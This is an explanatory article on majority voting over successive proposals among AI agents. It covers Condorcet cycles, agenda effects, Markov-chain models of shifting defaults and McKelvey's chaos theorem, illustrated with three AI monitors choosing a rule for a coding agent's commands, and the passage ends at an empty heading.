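# Majority voting on successive proposals among AI agents: cycles, order effects and limits on the number of proposals

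## How agents vote on successive proposals

Majority voting on successive proposals is a way for a group to settle a shared text, rule or decision. One member proposes a replacement for the current text, the group votes between the two, and the winner stands until someone proposes another replacement. Parliaments amend bills and clubs amend their bylaws in roughly this way. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also let groups of AI agents (language models that act through software tools and exchange messages) write and amend their own rules by similar methods. Most of our knowledge of how this process behaves comes from economic models of legislatures and from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes and preferences into joint decisions. The result can depend on the order of the proposals and who makes them, as well as on what the voters want.

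### The amendment procedure

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, an economic model of lawmaking, set out the standard form, known as the amendment procedure:

1. The process starts from an initial default, the version in force before anyone votes.
2. In each round someone proposes another version, and the voters choose by majority between the proposal and the current default.
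3. The winner of that vote becomes the default for the next round.
4. After the last round, the group adopts the version that won the final vote.

A version here means one complete state of the text, so an amendment that adds a clause to a ten-clause rule is a proposal for the eleven-clause version. Let x₀ be the initial default and aₜ the proposal in round t. If a majority votes for aₜ, the new default xₜ is aₜ; otherwise the default stays xₜ₋₁. After T rounds the outcome is x_T. Voters in the model care only about x_T, because earlier versions never take effect.

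Take three monitors, AI systems that watch what another AI system does and can step in. They share a rule for what happens when a coding agent tries to run a command outside its test environment, and any two of them can change the rule. There are four versions:

- W: log the command and let it run.
- X: hold the command until a second monitor approves it.
- Y: block the command.
- Z: hold the command until a human decides.

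Suppose Z is the initial default and someone proposes Y. Two monitors vote for Y, so Y becomes the default. In the next round someone proposes W, but only one monitor votes for it, so Y remains the default. If the process stops there, the group adopts Y.

Every vote in this process is a choice between moving to the proposed state of affairs (Yes) and keeping the present one (No), as Shapiro and Talmon (2019) describe in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*. The four steps don't prevent anyone from proposing a defeated version again. For example, Z lost to Y in round one, but someone could propose Z again in round three.

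Legislatures also use other formats. Horan's *Agendas in legislative decision-making* describes an "Anglo-American" format, in which voters compare versions in pairs and eliminate the loser of each vote, and a "Euro-Latin" format, in which they consider one version at a time and stop at the first that wins approval. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), the working-paper version of the lawmaking model, also mentions the backward agenda, in which voters first finish amending a bill and then choose between the amended bill and the original default. The amendment procedure set out above has no such final vote, so a version that displaced the initial default in round one never has to face that default again unless someone proposes it.

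### Four choices in the design

Among other things, the four steps don't specify who makes the proposals. Ali and colleagues assign this role to a single setter, modeled on a committee chair or party leader, which makes every proposal but has no vote. The setter cannot impose anything, since each proposal needs a majority, but the other agents can vote only on versions it proposes. A coordinating AI agent that drafts every amendment for a group of monitors would have the same role. Other designs let every voter propose, or pass the right to propose from one agent to the next.

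The agenda is the order in which proposals come to a vote. A designer can fix the agenda before voting starts, so that the third proposal is the same whatever happened in the first two votes. Under real-time proposing, the proposer picks each proposal after seeing the previous result. This lets the proposer fit each proposal to the current default, but Ali and colleagues point out that the proposer can no longer influence voters by committing to later proposals. A fixed agenda binds its author to later proposals that the author might not want to make when the time comes, and voters who know this may vote differently on earlier ones.

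Ali and colleagues assume a finite number of rounds and defend this with the example of a budget. A legislature cannot keep negotiating this year's budget into next year, and each proposal takes some time, so the number of proposals is limited. They also assume that everyone knows the number in advance, though they say their results carry over to cases where participants can foresee the end only once negotiations are under way. For AI agents, a designer can set a limit on the number of rounds. A shared rule that stays open to amendment for as long as the system runs is different, because the agents never know that a vote on it will be the last.

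The fourth choice is how far ahead the voters look, which a designer only partly controls. A myopic voter compares the proposal with the default and ignores later rounds. A sophisticated voter compares the final outcome if the proposal passes with the final outcome if it fails. Suppose Monitor 1 ranks the four versions Z, W, X, Y, from best to worst. The default is Z, the proposal is X, and Y will be put to a vote in one more round. Monitor 1 expects that Y would beat Z but lose to X. If it is myopic, it votes against X because it prefers Z. If it is sophisticated, it votes for X, because keeping Z now would lead to Y, its least favourite, whereas passing X would make X the final outcome.

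A sophisticated voter has to know or guess what proposals are coming and how the others will vote on them, and then reason backwards from the last round to the present one.

Both definitions also give each voter a single ranking that does not change when the default changes. Shapiro and Talmon dispute this, arguing that voters may rank sites for a hospital differently depending on where the hospital stands now, because moving it has costs of its own. A fixed ranking seems a fair first approximation for a rule that exists only as text, but it is a worse one if agents have already organised their work around the current rule.

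### Agents that already amend their own rules

Several research systems now use procedures similar to this one. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules that agents write for themselves with rules that an optimisation program finds for them. In the self-written condition, six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, play one of three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a common pool, or trading. Their constitution is an initially empty list of named rules that the software inserts into each agent's instructions. The agents hold a round of amendments every 10 turns, so there are eight rounds in the 80-turn grid game and four in each of the other two games, which last 40 turns.

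In each round an agent may propose up to two amendments. Each amendment adds, modifies or repeals a rule. The proposer supplies a justification and, for a new or modified rule, the wording that the other agents will read. The agents then vote YEA, NAY or ABSTAIN on each amendment and give a brief reason. An amendment passes if it receives more YEA than NAY votes. The software allows a debate before the vote, but the researchers switched it off.

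Abstentions do not count, so one YEA and five abstentions would be enough to change the constitution. A three-to-three tie leaves it unchanged. All of a round's amendments go on one ballot, and the agents vote on each against the current constitution, not against the other amendments. Six agents can put twelve amendments on a ballot, and two incompatible rewrites of the same rule can both win a majority. Under the amendment procedure, the second rewrite would have to beat the first. The agents' voting therefore resembles that procedure from one round to the next, but not within a round.

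The study lets every voter propose amendments during the game, with access to the current constitution and a summary of the game so far. The researchers fixed the number of rounds. The voting instructions tell agents to consider whether an amendment would improve stability and cooperation, whether it meets the group's needs, and whether someone could exploit it, but they don't include a reminder that further rounds may follow. The study also departs from the economic model by having agents play the next ten turns under whatever they have just adopted, which gives them reason to care about the intermediate versions as well as the last one.

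Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had agents write their laws as computer code. Five agents share a fishery for at most 12 rounds. After each harvest they talk, and they may propose one law per round as a short Python program. The software first tests the program on a copy of the game and sends faulty drafts back for up to two repairs. The agents then see a summary of the law and a report of the test, and the law passes if a majority votes for it. An enacted law runs every round and can change catch limits, move money or remove a member. In the baseline runs the agents made 2,171 proposals, and about a quarter became law. Rehm also ran a variant in which one agent could enact valid laws without a majority. The paper lists what voters see as one of the choices a designer has to make.

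*AgentCity* (2026) goes further, proposing a whole legislature of AI agents with enforcement on a blockchain. It takes its sequence of proposal, deliberation and approval from De CivAI, a system by Dai and colleagues (2025) in which language-model agents propose policies, discuss them and vote. Rehm notes that the design has no completed evaluation, so it is better evidence of what designers want to build than of how such a legislature would behave.

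### Judging a fact and choosing a version

People use majority votes for two purposes, and AI monitors are likely to confuse them. One is to pool judgements about a fact, such as whether a command was harmful, where there is a right answer regardless of the vote. The classic argument for using a majority here is Condorcet's jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states it with two conditions: each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and the voters' judgements are independent of each other given the truth. Under these conditions, a majority of three voters is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 89.6 per cent if each monitor is right 80 per cent of the time. This probability approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

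Both conditions can fail. If three monitors err independently and each is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time, less often than any one of them. Monitors built on the same model may make the same mistakes, and if all three always vote alike, their majority is no more accurate than a single monitor.

The other job is to choose between versions when the voters' preferences differ. For example, the monitors may have to decide whether the coding agent should wait for a human or whether to block the command. Three monitors could agree on every relevant fact, including how often such commands do damage and how long a human takes to answer, and still disagree about which version to adopt, because one puts more weight on avoiding delay and another on human control. Their disagreement is about preferences, so there is no correct answer. The theory of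 successive proposals deals with this second job. Given the voters' rankings, it predicts which version the procedure will select.

In practice, a single vote often reflects both factual beliefs and values. Monitor 1 may vote for Z over Y because it believes that most of the commands in question are harmless, or because it wants humans to keep the last word. More evidence could change the first reason but not the second. To find out which kind of disagreement a group has, a designer could let the monitors vote on the facts first and see how much they still disagree about the versions.

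### Why a majority, and why three versions are harder than two

There is a strong argument for using simple majority rule to choose between two versions, even if the vote is not good at finding the truth. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only voting rule for two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes (universal domain). Exchanging two voters' ballots must not change the result (anonymity). If every voter switches sides, the result must switch too (neutrality). If some voters move towards an option and nobody else moves, the result must not shift away from that option, and a tie must break in its favour (positive responsiveness). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of rules that fail a condition: extra votes for one member violate anonymity, and a two-thirds requirement for any change violates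 neutrality because it favours the default. A rule under which the default survives ties, as in the study by Niranjani and colleagues, also favours the default slightly. Formal models usually avoid ties by assuming an odd number of voters who all vote.

May's argument covers one vote between two versions. With three versions, a group has to hold more than one vote, and somebody must decide which pair comes first. Suppose X meets Y, and the winner meets Z. X has to win two votes and Z only one, so the procedure treats the versions unequally even though each vote is neutral. Horan observes that no agenda with more than two alternatives can satisfy neutrality, although the broad class of agendas he studies still satisfies anonymity and positive responsiveness. If one version would beat each of the others head to head, the unequal treatment doesn't change the result, because that version wins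 in any order. But there may be no such version, since one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X.

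## How a majority can prefer in a circle

Three voters are enough to produce such a loop. The monitors in the coding example choose among four versions: log the command and let it run (W), hold it for a second monitor (X), block it (Y), or hold it for a human (Z). They rank them as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Monitor 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
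| Monitor 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Each ranking could come from sensible priorities. Monitor 1 may prioritize keeping humans in control. It ranks Z first, W second because a human can still read the log afterwards, and Y last because blocking stops the coding agent's work. Monitor 2 may prioritize checking every command without waiting for a human. Monitor 3 may care most about preventing damage, and may distrust other monitors so much that it prefers a plain log to a mistaken approval.

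### Six votes and no winner

Four versions form six pairs, and the monitors can vote on each pair.

| Pair | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W or X | W | X | W | W beats X, 2–1 |
| X or Y | X | X | Y | X beats Y, 2–1 |
| Y or Z | Z | Y | Y | Y beats Z, 2–1 |
| Z or W | Z | Z | Z | Z beats W, 3–0 |
| Y or W | W | Y | Y | Y beats W, 2–1 |
| Z or X | Z | X | Z | Z beats X, 2–1 |

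The last column is the majority relation, the record of which version beats which. Its first four lines form a loop from W through X, Y and Z back to W. X, Y and Z also form a shorter loop, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Any such loop is a Condorcet cycle. Every version loses to at least one other, so the monitors have no Condorcet winner, meaning a version that beats every other head to head.

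All three monitors prefer Z to W, and no other vote is unanimous. Yet two-to-one votes lead from Z to W, since Y beats Z, X beats Y and W beats X.

Each monitor's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers one version to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. The group's majority preferences lack this property because a different pair of monitors forms each majority. Monitors 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, Monitors 2 and 3 prefer Y to Z, and Monitors 1 and 3 prefer Z to X. The Marquis de Condorcet described this result, now called the Condorcet paradox, in 1785.

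*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three versions. The monitors' loop of four shows why. The loop skips the vote between W and Y. If Y beats W, as it does here, then W, X and Y form a cycle. If W beat Y, then W, Y and Z would form one. A designer can therefore find out whether a group has any cycle by checking every set of three versions, which takes four checks for four versions.

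A group can have a Condorcet winner even when its majority preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four options in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, so the group still has a clear first choice.

### When the versions lie on a line

Some combinations of rankings can never produce a cycle. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, which Duncan Black analysed in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the versions can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes versions less the farther they lie from it on either side. Voters may have different favourites, but the same arrangement must work for all of them.

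By the median voter theorem, single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd. The winner is M, the favourite of the middle voter when voters are ordered by their favourites from left to right. In a vote between M and any version R to its right, every voter whose favourite is M or lies to the left of M prefers M, because R is farther away in the same direction. These voters include the middle voter and everyone earlier in the order, who together form a majority, so M beats R. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that M beats every version to its left.

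The same argument rules out cycles among the remaining versions. If some of them formed a cycle, we could remove every version outside it. The voters' preferences over the versions in the cycle would still be single-peaked, so one of these versions would beat all the others. But every version in a cycle loses to another one in it, so the cycle cannot exist.

The monitors' preferences are not single-peaked, however X, Y and Z are arranged on a line. If they were, no monitor would like the middle version least. But Monitor 1 likes Y least, Monitor 2 likes Z least and Monitor 3 likes X least, so none of the three versions can be in the middle.

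The versions can be ordered from most lenient to strictest as W, X, Z, Y. Suppose the monitors kept their favourites but ranked the other versions by how close they were to that favourite in strictness. Monitor 1 might then rank them Z, X, W, Y, Monitor 2 might rank them X, Z, Y, W, and Monitor 3 would rank them Y, Z, X, W. They would still disagree about which version is best, but Z, the middle favourite, would now beat X and Y by two votes to one and W by three to none. The cycle therefore arises because the monitors judge the versions by different standards, such as speed, human control and trust in other monitors, rather than disagreeing only about how strict to be.

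Single-peakedness violates universal domain, one of May's four conditions, because it excludes some combinations of rankings before anyone votes. It is plausible when the group is choosing a number, such as a spending limit or a waiting time, but much less plausible for a text with several clauses. Once versions differ in two or more independent respects, the guarantee generally no longer holds.

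### How often random rankings produce a cycle

Theorists often estimate how often cycles occur by assuming that each voter picks a ranking at random, independently of the others and with every ranking equally likely. They call this assumption impartial culture. With three voters and three versions, each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6³ = 216 combinations. A cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X needs at least two votes for each of these three results, or six in all. A voter with a consistent ranking can supply at most two, so each voter must supply exactly two, and each must be missing from a different majority. This happens only if the voters hold the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, one each. These rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, and the opposite cycle can arise in six more. The probability of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or about 5.6 per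 cent.

The chance that random rankings produce no Condorcet winner rises with the number of voters, towards a limit for three versions of 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8 per cent. It also rises with the number of versions. With three voters and four versions, as in the monitors' problem, the chance is one in nine. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to rank AI models by several measures at once, calculates how often three random rankings produce a majority relation without cycles. Its figures imply a cycle somewhere among the options in 32 per cent of cases with five options and 86 per cent with nine.

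Liu and colleagues extend this to large numbers of responses and apply it to a common method companies use to train language models. In this method, people compare pairs of responses, and a program uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. Because scores always put the responses in a consistent order, a reward model can match the majority's preferences only if these contain no cycle. They prove that, without ties, the absence of cycles is also sufficient. They then show that with three or more people and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√n with three people.

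Liu and colleagues proved this theorem for randomly generated rankings and did not measure cycles in real training data. They also relaxed impartial culture by letting some responses be more popular than others, in what they call the Luce model. Each person fills a ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The result still holds if the weights stay within fixed bounds, which means no response can be overwhelmingly more popular than the rest. The model still assumes that people rank independently.

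Real agents are unlikely to rank versions at random. They read the same instructions, often learned from much the same text, and may all recognise that a version is badly drafted. Shared judgements like these usually make cycles rarer. But a designer who gives each agent a different task could create a cycle that random rankings would produce only occasionally. The 5.6 per cent chance is also of little use for a particular set of agents with fixed rankings, because their majority preferences either form a cycle every time they vote or never do.

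Evidence from human voters also suggests that cycles are more common in small groups. They are very rare in large public elections. Andrew Myers, who runs an online polling service, found them in 17 per cent of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

### Cycles in comparisons of AI models

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles in real data by treating performance measures as voters and AI models as the options. They used results from the HELM evaluation suite on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, accuracy ranks GPT-4 first, Qwen1.5 second and GPT-3.5 third. Response time gives the order Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and output length gives GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two measures to one.

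At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. We can infer little from this about how common cycles are, because a subject counted if it had a single cycle among many combinations. The search covered every set of three models with complete results and every set of three measures from a total of six. With 22 models, that makes about 30,000 combinations per subject.

In the same study, the majority relation among three models ranked by three measures had a cycle in 1.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5.6 per cent for random rankings. With nine models, it had a cycle in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for random rankings. Real measures agree with each other far more than random rankings do, but not enough to prevent cycles when there are many options.

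A Condorcet winner often exists even when the majority relation doesn't rank all the options consistently. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven programs on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests, by accuracy and two kinds of running time. The rankings were not single-peaked on any of the 80 datasets, but the majority relation was a consistent ranking on 40, and another 21 had a Condorcet winner despite a cycle or tie. Single-peaked preferences are therefore sufficient but not necessary to avoid cycles, and a designer who finds that preferences aren't single-peaked should still check the head-to-head votes.

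### Judges that contradict themselves

A single language model can also produce a cycle if it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Researchers have studied this mainly in models that judge pairs of answers. Such a cycle comes from one inconsistent voter, whereas in the Condorcet paradox every voter is consistent.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models judge answers from trios of other models, showing them each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23 per cent. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than guessing. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of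 where it appears in the prompt, caused part of the inconsistency.

Later figures vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports inconsistency rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports less than 1 per cent for the largest models when they compare possible states of the world. The difficulty of the comparisons probably explains much of this difference. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), most inconsistency comes from pairs that are close in quality. Comparisons between amendments may therefore be prone to inconsistency, since two drafts of the same clause may differ by only a few words.

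*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges which reasoned step by step before choosing between two answers were more accurate but also more often inconsistent. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), between 10 and 28 per cent of a model's choices between names typically conflicted with the ranking that fitted them best, depending on how the question was worded.

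Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a single ranking with random errors, the usual explanation for a model's inconsistent choices, did not fully account for the choices of seven open-weight models. They used four tasks, each with 50 items, and asked about every pair repeatedly, with four wordings and in both orders. If a model has one ranking and makes only random errors, and it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other two choices. The models broke this rule more often than random error could explain, even when the wording and order were held constant. In a set of moral dilemmas about a runaway car, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old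 woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model behaves as if it contained several voters, each with a consistent ranking, and that a different voter may determine the answer each time. Statistical models with several rankings often predicted new choices better than those with one. The estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, both on the moral dilemmas. The evidence for separate rankings is indirect, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce a similar pattern.

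### Copies of one model and monitors with different objectives

If two of three monitors are copies that rank every version identically, they win every vote together. The majority preference then matches their ranking, so it cannot form a cycle, but the third monitor never affects the result. Cycles are also impossible in any group where more than half the voters share one ranking.

Gordienko and colleagues' data show the same effect with measures that are only nearly identical. There were no cycles when all three voters were measures of accuracy, which differed mainly in how strictly they matched an answer's wording. Two measures of accuracy and one of efficiency produced cycles in 0.06 per cent of cases. One measure of accuracy with response time and length of output produced them in 19 per cent.

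Using more copies does not help if the copies are inconsistent in the way Chawla and colleagues describe. Suppose a model follows the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y equally often, and each copy draws one of them afresh for every vote. A single copy then chooses X over Y two-thirds of the time. By the jury theorem's formula for three independent voters, a majority of three copies does so about 74 per cent of the time, and the same holds for Y over Z and for Z over X. Adding copies removes random errors, but it also makes all three results more certain, which reinforces the cycle already present in the model's average choices.

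Cycles can return when monitors have different objectives, even if each monitor is perfectly consistent. Suppose the monitors get new instructions and rank only X, Y and Z. One told to keep the coding agent helpful might rank X, Z, Y, because a second monitor answers quickly and blocking gets nothing done. One told to limit costs might rank Y, X, Z, because blocking is cheap and human time is expensive. One told to prevent harm might rank Z, Y, X, because it rates human judgement highest and someone could fool a second monitor. X then beats Z, Z beats Y, and Y beats X.

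The cycle would disappear if the safety monitor thought blocking was safer than asking a human and ranked Y, Z, X, because Y would then beat both other versions. Giving monitors separate objectives makes a cycle possible, but one occurs only when their rankings disagree in a particular pattern.

Performance measures are also an imperfect stand-in for agents. A measure of response time ignores accuracy, whereas a language model told to limit costs may still give some weight to safety, which would bring its ranking closer to the others. The experiments with self-written constitutions do not show how much this matters. The votes in the study by Niranjani and colleagues would reveal a cycle only if the agents happened to vote on every pair in it. To find out, a researcher would have to ask each agent about every pair of versions, several times and in both orders, and check whether its choices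 were consistent before counting the majorities.

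## Why the process may never settle

Suppose the three monitors are myopic, meaning that they compare each proposal only with the default, and nobody has set a last round. A version can then stay in force permanently only if no available proposal beats it. A proposal beats a version if more than half of the voters prefer it to that version, and it is available if some agent is able and willing to propose it.

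The core is the set of versions that no other version beats. Under the formal definitions in *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters* (2022), a Condorcet winner is always the only member of the core. If the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two versions equally, any version in the core is also a Condorcet winner, because a version that never loses must beat every other. In that case, when every version is available, the process can settle only on a Condorcet winner, and it cannot settle if there isn't one.

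Each of the monitors' four versions loses a majority vote to another, so voting may never settle. But if no agent ever proposed X, Y would stay in force indefinitely, because only X beats it.

Ties can create other stopping points. Two agents with opposite preferences over two versions keep whichever they start with. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, study an even number of voters, at least four, choosing among points in a space where the core is a single interior point. That point may only tie with some others, so one vote may not be enough to reach it. They prove that there is still a finite chain of majority votes to it from any starting point.

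When a Condorcet winner exists, myopic voters adopt it as soon as someone proposes it. If software proposes one of the three other versions at random each round, adoption takes three rounds on average. In *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024), randomly drawn agents propose in their own interest. With single-peaked preferences, they reach the Condorcet winner within a few rounds, and in two if, for example, the initial default is not extreme.

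### The monitors' rule as a Markov chain

Even without a Condorcet winner, we can work out how often each version is the default. Suppose that in each round the software draws one of the three other versions at random and the monitors vote on it. The probability that a version becomes the next default then depends only on the current default, so the process is a Markov chain.

| Default now | W next | X next | Y next | Z next |
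|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| X | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Y | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For example, Y and Z both beat W, so W survives only if the software draws X.

Let w, x, y and z be the long-run shares of time that the process spends on the four versions. Over a long period, the process must enter each version as often as it leaves it.

- It leaves W at rate 2w/3 and enters it only from X, at rate x/3, so x = 2w.
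- It leaves X at rate 2x/3 and enters it only from Y, at rate y/3, so y = 2x = 4w.
- It leaves Z at rate z/3 and enters it from W and X, at rate (w + x)/3, so z = w + x = 3w.

The shares add up to 1, so 10w = 1. W is in force 10 per cent of the time, X 20 per cent, Y 40 per cent and Z 30 per cent. Monitors replace W or X in two rounds out of three, and Y or Z in one out of three. So the default changes in about 43 per cent of all rounds (0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/3), and this rate never falls.

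After five rounds, the chance that each version is in force is within about two percentage points of its long-run share, whatever the initial default was. But the rule keeps changing, so the version in force still depends on when one looks. After the thousandth vote it will most likely be Y, and there is then a one in three chance that the next vote will replace Y.

Y is in force most often because it beats two other versions and loses only to X. X and W each beat one version, but X is in force twice as often as W because it beats Y. W is in force a tenth of the time, even though all three monitors prefer Z to W.

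### How the choice of challengers changes the shares

A designer might try to save time by skipping proposals that are bound to fail. The software would then draw at random from the default and the versions that beat it. Or it could draw a monitor at random and let that monitor propose its favorite among the versions that would win, or keep the default if it prefers that. The same method gives the shares for all three arrangements.

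| Source of the challenger | W | X | Y | Z | Rounds that change the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the other three versions | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Random draw from the default and the versions that beat it | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% | 57% |
| A randomly drawn monitor's own choice | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |

Self-interested proposers eliminate W. It could return only by replacing X, but the two monitors who want to replace X both prefer Z to W. The rule then cycles from Z to Y to X and back to Z, and it changes more often than under either random draw.

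Skipping proposals that cannot win makes W more common, and it has a similar effect when there are many more versions. In one example, three voters each prefer points closer to their own ideal, and the three ideals form a nearly equilateral triangle on a grid of 25,921 points. For every point outside the triangle, there is another that all three voters prefer. In the long run, the default is inside the triangle 67 per cent of the time if challengers are drawn from the whole grid, but only 39 per cent if they are drawn from just the default and the points that beat it. Relatively few points beat a central default, so draws from the whole grid often leave it in force, whereas draws from the smaller set replace it almost every round. Even with draws from the whole grid, no single point is in force as much as 1 per cent of the time.

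Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1981), in *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models*, proved a general result of this kind for a model in which the challenger is always a random point that beats the default. Under majority rule, the share of time the default spends in each region approaches a limit, even if every point belongs to a cycle. When the voters come close to having a Condorcet winner, the default spends most of its time near the middle of their ideal points. Ferejohn and his coauthors conclude that in such cases the chaos is "not probabilistically significant". A designer could accept this if the rule only has to stay within a tolerable range, but not if it has to stay the same.

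### Convergence among agents that look ahead

Airiau and Endriss note in *Iterated Majority Voting* (2009) that voting may go on forever when randomly drawn agents make the proposals. They therefore add a deadline and assume that the agents know each other's preferences and reason back from the last round. In one example, three agents choose among states a, b and c, and a majority prefers c to a, b to c, and a to b. As the deadline moves further away, the agents' expected payoffs approach 2.08, 2.65 and 2.76, whichever state they start from.

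Convergence here means that the starting point stops affecting expected payoffs, though the agents can still end in different states on different occasions. In simulations with 15 states, an odd number of agents and payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range, the process always converged. Ties made convergence less frequent. With 100 agents, the process converged about 80 per cent of the time under majority rule and never when a proposal needed at least 60 per cent of the votes.

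Airiau and Endriss also show that looking ahead can keep a group from reaching its Condorcet winner. In their example, one state gives all three agents a payoff of 4 and beats every other state. But from a state with payoffs 2, 6 and 2, the first and third agents would each rather propose a different state that gives them 6. Myopic agents would still reach the Condorcet winner, because it beats both of those states and someone would then want to propose it.

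### A chain of votes from any point to any other

Cycles become far more extensive when versions differ by degrees in two or more respects. Suppose the monitors have agreed to hold commands for a human and must now set how many minutes a command may wait before they block it and how many commands the coding agent may submit per hour. Each version is a pair of these numbers, which can be plotted as a point in a plane. Monitor 1's ideal is (10, 10), Monitor 2's is (20, 10) and Monitor 3's is (10, 20). Of any two points, each monitor prefers the one with the shorter straight-line distance to its ideal.

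Every default can be beaten by some majority. Any two of the three monitors form a majority, and unless the default lies on the line segment between their ideals, both would gain from moving it closer to that segment. An unbeaten default would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle formed by the monitors' ideals, which is impossible.

*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) gives the general condition for an unbeaten point, which Charles Plott found in 1967. With an odd number of voters who judge by distance and have different ideals, an unbeaten point must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideals lie in exactly opposite directions from it. With three voters, all three ideals must therefore lie on one straight line. Moving one ideal slightly off the line removes the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet winner almost never exists in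 two dimensions.

The monitors can then vote their way out of the triangle altogether. The table shows the distance of each version from each monitor's ideal.

| | Minutes, commands | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13, 13 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| Vote 1 | 16, 16 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2 and 3 |
| Vote 2 | 16, 5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 1 and 2 |
| Vote 3 | 5, 5 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 1 and 3 |
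| Vote 4 | 24, 24 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 2 and 3 |

Four majority votes have moved the rule to 24 minutes and 24 commands, although no monitor wants more than 20 of either. All three monitors prefer the original version and could restore it unanimously in a fifth vote.

At each step, a proposer reflects the default across the line through two monitors' ideals. Both monitors are exactly as far from the reflected point as from the default, so a proposal just short of that point wins both their votes. By choosing the right line each time, the proposer can move the default further and further out.

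Miller turns this into a proof using median lines, which have no more than half of the ideals on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. For the monitors, it is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with its centre near (12.9, 12.9) and a radius r of about 2.9. If there is no Condorcet winner, every point loses to some point further from the centre of the yolk. Every point beats all points that are more than 2r further from the centre than it is. To get from any point A to any point B, a proposer can therefore move the default outwards from A until it is more than 2r further from the centre than B, and then propose B.

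*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proved the theorem for voters who judge by distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended it to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. In this version, a chain of majority votes links virtually any two points, including points that every voter likes less than some alternative. Cycles can fail to cover the whole space only under extremely restrictive conditions.

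In *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978), Schofield studied continuous paths, on which the default moves gradually instead of jumping. The two results differ, though people often treat them as one theorem. Miller points out that in two dimensions a continuous path cannot go much beyond the area where no change would please everyone. For the monitors, this area is the triangle. In Vote 1, the default jumps across the line between the ideals of Monitors 2 and 3. If it moved gradually, these two would stop agreeing as soon as it reached that line.

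### Conditions and exceptions

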